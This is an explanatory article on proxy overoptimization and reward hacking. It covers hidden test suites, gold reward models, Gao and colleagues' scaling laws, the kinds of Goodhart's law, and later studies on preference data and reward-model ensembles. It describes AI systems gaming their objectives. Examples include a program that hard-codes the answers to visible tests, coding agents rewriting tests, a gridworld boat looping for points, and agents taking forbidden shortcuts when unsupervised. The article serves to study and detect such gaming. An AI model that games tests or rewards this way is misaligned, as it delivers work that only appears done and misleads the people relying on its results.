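# Gold reward models and hidden test suites as detectors of proxy overoptimization

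## What a withheld signal is and how it exposes gaming

Proxy overoptimization happens when an AI system keeps raising its score on a stand-in measure (the proxy) while the result people actually want (the ground truth) stops improving or gets worse. Developers use proxies because the ground truth is hard to measure. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example "How factually accurate is this claim?" A person needs time and care to answer that question once, and a training run needs an answer for every output, so developers build a score that is easier to compute and train the system to raise it.

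A developer who looks only at the proxy cannot tell a good run from a gamed one, because the proxy score rises in both. Researchers who study the problem therefore add a withheld signal, a second measure of quality that plays no part in training. Their experiments combine this signal with a proxy and an optimizer, which is any procedure that finds outputs with higher proxy scores, whether it retrains the system or picks the best of several attempts. The researchers must only observe the withheld signal, because if anyone uses it to choose between outputs, it becomes part of the proxy.

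### A sorting function with three stored answers

Suppose someone asks a coding system for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and supplies three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should become 1, 2, 3; the list 5, 4 should become 4, 5; and the list 9, 7, 8 should become 7, 8, 9. The system can run these tests any number of times, and the task counts as finished when all three pass.

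One program passes the three tests without sorting. It stores the three lists and their answers in a table, returns the stored answer when the input is one of those lists, and returns any other list unchanged. The three tests are visible tests, meaning tests that the coding system can run or that earn it reward, and both this program and one that really sorts pass all of them.

The developers also write a fourth test for the same task but keep it from the coding system. This hidden test (some authors say "held-out" or "private") checks that 10, 2, 6 comes back as 2, 6, 10. The program with the table returns 10, 2, 6 and fails, while the real sorting program passes. The visible-hidden gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests, which is 100 percentage points for the table and zero for the sorter. Here the visible pass rate is the proxy, the optimizer is whatever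 process rewrites the program until the tests pass, and the fourth test is the withheld signal. The ground truth is whether the function sorts every list that a user might give it, which no finite number of tests can establish.

The table is a case of reward hacking because it gets a high proxy score without doing the intended task. The gap is good evidence of reward hacking, but relying on it can lead to both false alarms and misses. For example, an honest program might have a bug that makes it compare numbers as if they were words, so that 10 comes before 2. It would pass the visible tests, which contain only single digits, but return 10, 2, 6 on the hidden test, the same wrong answer that the table gave. Flagging it as gaming would be a false alarm. A miss would occur if the hidden test happened to use a list already in order, such as 1, 4, 7, because the table would return the list unchanged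 and pass.

If the developer reports the failed fourth test to the coding system and asks for another attempt, the system's easiest fix is to store a fourth answer.

### Reward models and how optimizers push on them

Few requests to a language model come with tests. For open-ended requests, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model on many such comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is the proxy, and it can be wrong wherever the human comparisons were few or misleading.

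To find out how wrong the proxy is, researchers could ask people to judge the optimized answers too, at many points along the run and in large enough numbers to average out disagreement. Because this is expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed reward model of six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). This gold reward model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels as they would have from people's choices. The researchers then optimized answers for a small model's score, while the gold model scored the same answers without influencing the optimization. Within the experiment, the gold model's score is the truth by definition, and the researchers can check it at any point at almost no cost.

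Gao and colleagues used two optimizers, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n, the simpler one, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The language model itself does not change, so all the improvement comes from selection, but that improvement can still be large. In WebGPT, a question-answering system that browsed the web, OpenAI found that the best of 64 answers beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, though the 64 attempts also visited many more websites. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step, so each round starts from where the previous one ended.

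Researchers compare light and heavy optimization using KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which measures how far the optimized system's answers have moved from those of the original model. It is zero when the two give the same answers equally often, and its unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms. A procedure that accepts only answers from the top tenth of the original model's output has moved about 2.3 nats, and one that accepts only the top hundredth has moved about 4.6. Best-of-n, which keeps the best of n answers, moves slightly less than accepting only the top 1/n. The best of 64 answers is about 3.2 nats from the original model. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers to every prompt, so researchers use reinforcement learning when they want to optimize that heavily.

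A given KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimization under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in reaching its best result and in declining from it. KL divergence can therefore rank two runs of the same optimizer by how hard they have optimized, but it is a poor guide for comparing different optimizers.

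Overoptimization means continuing to optimize a proxy after the true result has stopped improving or started to get worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose at first and later fell. The term overlaps with reward hacking, and usage is inconsistent. Gao and colleagues treat overoptimization of reward models as a special case of reward hacking, while *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists it among the synonyms and near relatives. Separating the terms is still useful, because reward hacking can be found in a particular output, while overoptimization is found over the course of a run. The table of stored answers is a hack even if the coding system wrote it on the first attempt. A chatbot whose answers grow slightly longer with each round of training may pass its peak quality without ever giving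 an answer that anyone would call a cheat.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The general principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Gao and colleagues trace the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin's 1996 essay on accountability.

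Goodhart's law does not specify how a measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less able than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

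In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal does not hold. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a rule linking readings to storm damage fails for the worst storms. Gao and colleagues describe the equivalent for a reward model. If longer answers were always better in its training comparisons, it will keep rewarding length even when the extra words no longer help.

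The causal kind arises when someone intervenes on the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the marks in a grade book does not improve what students have learned. Similarly, if good answers tend to be long only because informative answers take more words, padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative.

The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to capture this kind, because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their findings might break down once models could. By 2026, Wang and colleagues were listing the rewriting of tests as a typical form of reward hacking in coding agents.

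These distinctions affect how to interpret a withheld signal. Gao and colleagues show that if the noise is well behaved (normally distributed, for example) and nothing else is wrong, the true score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly than the proxy predicts. A withheld signal that lags behind the proxy may therefore reflect only noise. One that falls probably has another cause, and Gao and colleagues expect that in their experiments it is mostly the extremal kind. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that noise alone can reverse the relationship if very large errors are common enough. Among the outputs with the top proxy scores, a higher score then goes with a worse true result.

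### Two forerunners

Machine-learning practitioners have long kept a test set of examples that a model never trains on to catch overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is a closer precedent. It presents a set of small grid-based games in which the agent receives a visible reward and the researchers also compute a performance function that the agent never observes. In one game, a boat earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the correct direction, so it can keep scoring by moving back and forth over a single tile, while the hidden function counts its progress around the track.

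In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these games into text and gave them to language models. In one game, a supervisor is present in half the episodes and punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut. The hidden reward function applies the penalty whether or not the supervisor is there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. When they trained smaller open models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores grew.

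Çağatan and Zhao's results also include cases resembling a false alarm and a miss. The prompts did not state the aim of each game, so a low hidden score could come from confusion as easily as from gaming. In the boat game, telling one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that vagueness is not the main problem, since a sibling model that reasons at length before acting reached 48.42 without the instruction. Even so, that one instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The miss came in a game that tests whether an agent accepts being shut down. The reasoning sibling scored a near-perfect 41.27 on the hidden measure, but its written reasoning shows that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to pick up. A withheld signal of this sort measures what a system did, so explaining why it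 did it requires other evidence.

### Trial and error needs a visible error

Engineers in most fields build something, watch it fail and repair it, and many people in AI expect to fix proxy failures the same way. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, makes the general argument that the way to make the next system safe is to release systems step by step and learn from their use. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the post pushes the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A rule like that depends heavily on how easy it is to find evidence of failure.

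Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, is optimistic about reward hacking in particular. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he counts it among the easily detectable problems that developers can train away, and he does not expect the field to fail at that. His optimism depends on a person being able to read a record of what the system did and judge it directly, which gives developers ground truth and lets them iterate. They lose that ground truth when the work is too complex for the person to follow. He thought that people could still follow and judge the work of current models.

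Training on human approval removes the faults that judges notice and leaves the ones they overlook, so the remaining faults are, on average, harder to see without a second measure. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers supply that measure themselves, either by writing tests in advance and withholding them or by appointing a gold reward model as the judge, which can then score any answer. Leike and colleagues point out that in real applications the true performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and that the designer has no more access to it than the agent does. The experiments can measure how far a proxy drifts before anyone relying on it alone would notice, and how good a substitute for the true function has to be to catch the drift sooner.

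## How a gold reward model traces the rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to plot the true score against the amount of optimization. The true score followed one simple formula under best-of-n sampling and another under reinforcement learning, and both formulas rise to a peak and then fall.

### The setup

The experiments used language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The policy, which is the model that writes the answers, came in two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both had already trained on human-written examples of following instructions. The gold model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models on human preferences, and the prompts were the same broad mix of language tasks used there.

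The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt. The gold model scored both and labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however narrow the margin. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons this way. They also tried sampling the labels, but the results were noisier. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the comparisons and used the other 10,000 to check how well each proxy predicted the gold model's choice on unfamiliar pairs. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters did little better than guessing, so the researchers left them out.

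Gao and colleagues then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change its preferences, so they shifted every reward model to give the unoptimized policy an average score of 0. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the unoptimized policy's average. Finally, they rescaled each proxy to match its confidence in its preferences to the gold model's as closely as possible, so that the gap between the two scores would be meaningful.

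The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different from them. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 and −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. The proxy score rose each time, while the gold score fell and then rose. The gold model also scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", which few people would do, and its scores are the truth here only by definition.

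### Measuring how much optimization took place

Best-of-n is convenient for this kind of study because one batch of answers yields the whole curve. Suppose researchers draw N answers to a prompt and rank them by proxy score. OpenAI describes a way to find the average gold score of best-of-n for any smaller n by considering every possible group of n answers at once, which is better than repeatedly picking n answers at random. Best-of-n selects the answer ranked k-th from the bottom only when the other n − 1 members of its group all rank below it. That happens in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible groups, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three answers and n = 2, the top answer is selected from two of the three pairs, the middle one from one and the bottom one from none. Weighting each answer's gold score by the fraction of groups in which it is selected gives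 the exact average over all groups.

The distance from the original policy also comes from a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a short proof that replaces each answer with its percentile u under the proxy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any percentile. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the best-of-n density to the ordinary density, taken over best-of-n answers. That average is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

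Gao and colleagues treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely comes up twice among the n samples, which roughly requires n² times the probability of the most likely answer to be far below 1. At n = 60,000, every answer's probability must be far below one in 3.6 billion. Long answers easily meet this condition, but "A sponge" probably does not, so the formula may overstate the distance at the far end of the curve for prompts with short answers.

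### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. For best-of-n the gold score fits

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it fits

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both, R is the gain over the unoptimized policy. The positive coefficients α and β are fitted to the data separately for each optimizer and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the climb bends downwards.

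The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β). Putting that distance back into the formula gives a height of α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, exactly twice as far out as the peak. (Gao and colleagues' caption to their plot of predicted maximum scores gives α/(2β), which is the position of the peak and not its height.)

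For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. The curve peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times that distance. The gain returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far as the peak, so this curve falls more gradually than it rises.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, which do not come from the experiments, the best-of-n curve peaks at a true reward of 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about n = 1,400 under the KL formula.

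| Answers drawn per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

Drawing four answers gives more than half of the best possible gain, and drawing 64 gives over 90 percent. After the peak, drawing 43 times as many answers lowers the gain by only 0.09. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, but nobody could draw enough answers to see it. Such a shallow decline is also hard to detect with human raters. If scores near the peak still vary by about one standard deviation, it takes roughly a thousand scored answers at each of the two points for a drop of 0.09 to be twice its standard error, and disagreement among raters would raise that number.

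Reinforcement learning reaches much greater distances. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again chosen only for illustration, the true reward peaks at d = 4.5 (20 nats) with a gain of 1.79, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 12.2 (148 nats). In the settings OpenAI had studied before this experiment, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

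The slope of the reinforcement-learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches 0, which would mean that training at first improves the answers infinitely fast. Gao and colleagues say that the formula probably does not hold there. A result by Mroueh supports this. If the rewards of the original policy's answers have tails no fatter than a normal distribution's, no optimizer can gain more than √2·σ·d, where σ sets the spread of those rewards. For normally distributed gold scores with variance 1, the limit is 1.41d, and a curve with infinite slope at the origin must exceed it near d = 0.

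Gao and colleagues tried two replacements for the logarithm, both with a finite slope. Using log(1 + d) instead of log d gave substantially worse predictions at larger distances. Using a power of d required an extra coefficient, and the best fits made the power so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway. They kept the logarithm because it fitted and extrapolated best, though they had no theory to explain it.

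### How well the formulas predicted new data

A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves that rise and then fall, so the better test is whether it predicts new data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still fit.

The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. Gao and colleagues note in the 2023 conference version that they chose that formula after seeing all the data. They estimated its coefficients from the early part of each run and checked them against the rest, which tested the coefficients but not the choice of formula.

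Even the best-of-n test extends the range of d, the variable in the formula, by only 30 percent. Raising n sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000 answers, increases d from about 2.4 to about 3.2. The test supports the formula slightly past the peak but provides almost no evidence about the decline further out.

All the results in the paper come from one kind of task, although Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves for WebGPT. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposed a law that combines the KL budget with the number of comparisons.

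### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew. These changes were smooth and roughly equal for each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameters.

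That regularity let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. Under reinforcement learning, small changes in β shift the peak substantially because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the peak from 1.79 to 2.24 and doubles the KL divergence at which it occurs.

Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues measured this with the validation loss, the prediction error on held-out comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of log 2, about 0.693. A proxy trained on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times lowered it only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score after optimization. Training once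 on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. More training steps did not make up for a shortage of distinct examples.

Larger proxies did not pass the 2,000 mark noticeably sooner than smaller ones. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say it may be specific to their setup.

They also asked whether validation loss alone determines how much optimization a proxy can withstand, regardless of the proxy's size and training data. This would be useful to developers, because measuring validation loss requires only a set of ordinary comparisons and no scores of optimized answers. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence that it does.

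### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not start to overoptimize the proxy noticeably sooner than a smaller one. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and got similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from better answers and had less to gain, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the improvement measured by the proxy and the improvement measured by the gold model was also nearly the same for both. They interpret this gap as a measure of how far the policy exploits the proxy.

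The paper suggests that a larger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations, without optimizing the reward any harder. The evidence is weak because it covers only two policy sizes. The paper also stresses the limitation that neither policy could plan an attack on the reward model.

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with KL divergence, hoping to keep the policy where the proxy is reliable. In these experiments, the penalty changed how much KL divergence the policy reached, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty. Adding a penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping a run without one early.

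At the same KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one but the same gold scores, so the gap between the two scores was larger. Anyone comparing the runs on proxy score alone would have concluded that the penalty helped. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, and warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows the growth of KL divergence too. That limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

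The two optimizers also look more alike when the horizontal axis shows proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold than best-of-n and later reaches a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues consider proxy score another possible measure of how much optimization has taken place, because both methods directly raise it. It fits better across methods than KL divergence, since a policy can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score.

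### What α and β might measure

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to the regressional and extremal kinds of Goodhart's law. The regressional part rests on a formula. Let the gold score be X, and let the proxy score be X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, then among answers with proxy score x̂ the average gold score is

E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

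where E is an average and Var a variance. The same expression holds approximately if the noise is not normal but always stays within a narrow band.

Suppose the gold score and the noise both average zero and have equal variance. The fraction is then one half, so an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and the rest is expected to be noise. If the noise has only a third of the gold score's variance, the fraction rises to three quarters and the expected gold score to 1.5.

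Such noise cannot produce the measured downturn by itself, because the fraction in the formula is a positive constant, so the predicted true reward keeps rising with the proxy score. When the variances are equal, a proxy score of 4 predicts a true reward of 2, and a proxy score of 6 predicts 3.

Proxy scores and the α term of the gold score both grow roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term, which bends the gold score downwards, mostly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. On this reading, β falls with proxy size because larger proxies are more robust and keep working further from their training data.

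Fat-tailed error in the proxy is a rival explanation for the rise and fall of true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an optimizer that accepts only answers above a steadily rising proxy threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and its tails are thin enough, the average true quality of accepted answers rises without limit, provided that true quality has no upper bound. If the tails are fat enough compared with those of true quality, that average eventually falls back to the original policy's level, because almost every accepted answer passes the threshold because of a huge error and is otherwise ordinary.

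So independent noise can make quality rise and then fall, but in the limit quality only returns to its starting level. Gao and colleagues' formulas, extended far enough, go below zero and keep falling. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. This is evidence against the rival explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they examined total scores instead of errors and used different reward models from Gao and colleagues.

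Mroueh's theory comes closer to accounting for the downturn. He derives a ceiling on the gold gain under reinforcement learning that consists of a term in d minus a term in KL divergence, which resembles the best-of-n formula. This assumes that the proxy overrates answers, and more so as the policy moves away from the original. The fall comes from that assumption, so the theory describes extremal error more than it explains it. The ceiling also differs from the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, which has a logarithm in its second term.

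The division between α and β is loose. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in these experiments, so the α gap could contain both. When a commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement objected that Goodhart effects should not separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that at least some of regressional Goodhart does separate cleanly, but "the rest is a bit blurry".

### Retraining the proxy in rounds

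If the gold score falls because the policy has left the region that the proxy's training data covered, collecting fresh comparisons from the current policy and training a new proxy on them should help. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much it would help. They split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a new proxy for every round, and assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The second assumption has some support in their data, where KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

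Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining adds β·d·log k to the gold score. It does not reduce the losses that appear in α, because a new proxy with the same amount of noise wastes the same share of the optimization.

Taken literally, the formula implies that k rounds move the peak to k times the distance and make it k times as high, because they add β log k to α. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the best gold gain from 1.79 to 7.2 standard deviations. Each round would travel as far as the single-round peak and collect its full gain again, but this depends on the fourth proxy guiding the much-changed policy as well as the first guided the original. For a fixed total distance, more rounds also mean shorter steps, which approach the region near zero where the formula's slope is impossibly steep.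 Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, but they did not determine that number and ran no experiment with several rounds.

### The proxy's own curve

The proxy scores were harder to fit than the gold scores. For best-of-n, the proxy curve bends slightly with d, and a straight-line fit did not work well even though the curve looks straight. The formulas that fit the gold scores gave much smaller values of β when applied to the proxy scores, and they systematically underestimated the proxy scores at larger distances for both optimizers. After an early bend, the proxy score appears to grow at a roughly steady rate with d, with a few outliers among the smallest proxies and datasets.

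For detection, this matters more than the good fit of the gold curves. Outside an experiment, a developer usually has only the proxy score and the KL divergence. The peak depends on α and β, which Gao and colleagues could estimate only from gold scores. The proxy score keeps climbing past the gold peak, and no known feature marks where the peak occurs. In these experiments the proxy scores routinely exceeded their fitted curves, so if a developer fits a curve to the early part of a run and the proxy score later rises above it, that is weak evidence of gaming.

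Knowing the usual peak KL divergence for similar runs would help, and the two policy sizes agree closely enough to suggest that this peak might carry over from one policy to another. It would not carry over from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, or from a 12-million-parameter proxy to a 3-billion-parameter one. Even a peak measured under the right conditions would probably understate the problem, because Gao and colleagues say that their synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. They add that the underestimate is likely to worsen as the proxy approaches the gold model in size.

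## What moves the peak: preference data, label noise, ensembles and retraining

The peak in gold score is the most a developer can gain from optimizing against a proxy, so later researchers used the gold-model design to look for ways to raise that peak or reduce the decline after it. They varied the number and quality of the preference comparisons, combined several proxies, dropped the separate reward model, and retrained the proxy during the run.

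### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, proposes one. It starts from a simplified picture of training. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability p. The developer learns about the rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and may move the policy at most K nats from the original. The original policy chooses without regard to reward and so earns the average. Under these assumptions no method can beat that average by more than

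σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two limits inside the braces applies. K limits how hard the developer optimizes, and the logarithm limits how much the developer can know. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of which are relevant to a given prompt, and the extra 1 accounts for the option of settling for an average answer. The factor σ appears because choosing well gains little when all the answers are about equally good.

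By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity under the new policy is at most the KL divergence K plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old policy. Applying this to the reward gain multiplied by a positive number t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K), which is the limit of √2·σ·d that Mroueh also derived, with d = √K.

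The second limit does not depend on divergence. If an answer appears in no comparison, the data give no reason to think it better than average, so no policy can do better than always choosing the truly best of the relevant answers in the comparisons. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM. Neither step depends on how the developer trains the proxy. The MIT researchers also show that comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers gets within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large.

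Because of the logarithm, the cap on the gain rises slowly with extra data. With p = 1, the cap is about 4.2σ for 3,000 comparisons and about 5.2σ for 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in labelling raises the attainable reward by 24 percent. The same increase helps more when p is smaller. With p = 0.01, it raises the cap from 2.9σ to 4.2σ, or 45 percent. The formula also gives a rough limit on useful optimization, because moving the policy further than log(1 + 2pM) nats cannot raise the cap. With p = 1, that limit is about 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. However, p is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another, and a developer has no direct way to measure it.

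With M fixed, the upper bound rises as K grows and then stays flat, so it allows the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed but doesn't explain it. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The fall has to come from something the theory leaves out, most plausibly extremal Goodhart.

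### How well the data law fits

To test the predicted dependence on M, the MIT researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-Nemotron family as gold. That model supplied every label, with no human judgments, although the researchers call this a "real-world annotation setup". The prompts came from real users of Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so more data meant a wider range of prompts. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192.

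They fitted a + b·√(log M) to these peaks. With noiseless labels, R², the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was between 0.970 and 0.992. In a second version the gold model's labels were random draws that favoured the better answer, and 33.6 percent of them came out differently from the noiseless ones. R² then dropped to between 0.947 and 0.963. For the 0.6B proxy under best-of-n with noiseless labels, the rival forms compare as follows:

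| Assumed growth of the peak | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fits better for the larger proxies. Steeply diminishing returns to data are therefore well supported, but the exact curve is less certain.

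The fit also tests only the shape of the law, not its level, because a and b are free. Best-of-8,192 is only about 8 nats from the original policy. If p were close to 1, the K limit would be the smaller one once M passed about 1,500, and the cap would stop rising over most of the tested range. The measured peaks kept growing, so either p is below about 0.005 or the gains ran well under the cap. The researchers trained no policy. Their second optimizer imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 answers, so the law remains untested at the much greater distances from the original policy that reinforcement learning reaches.

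### Ensembles and label noise

Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, therefore reused Gao and colleagues' design both with correct labels and with a quarter of the comparisons deliberately mislabelled. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, an open toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

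They trained five proxies instead of one, all on the same data, and combined the scores in three ways. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case optimization, takes the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalizes disagreement. Suppose four proxies give answer A a score of 1 and the fifth wrongly gives it 6, while all five give answer B 1.5. Answer A ranks higher under the mean, 2 to 1.5. Answer B ranks higher under worst-case optimization, 1.5 to 1, and under uncertainty-weighted optimization, 1.5 to 0 if the multiplier is 0.5.

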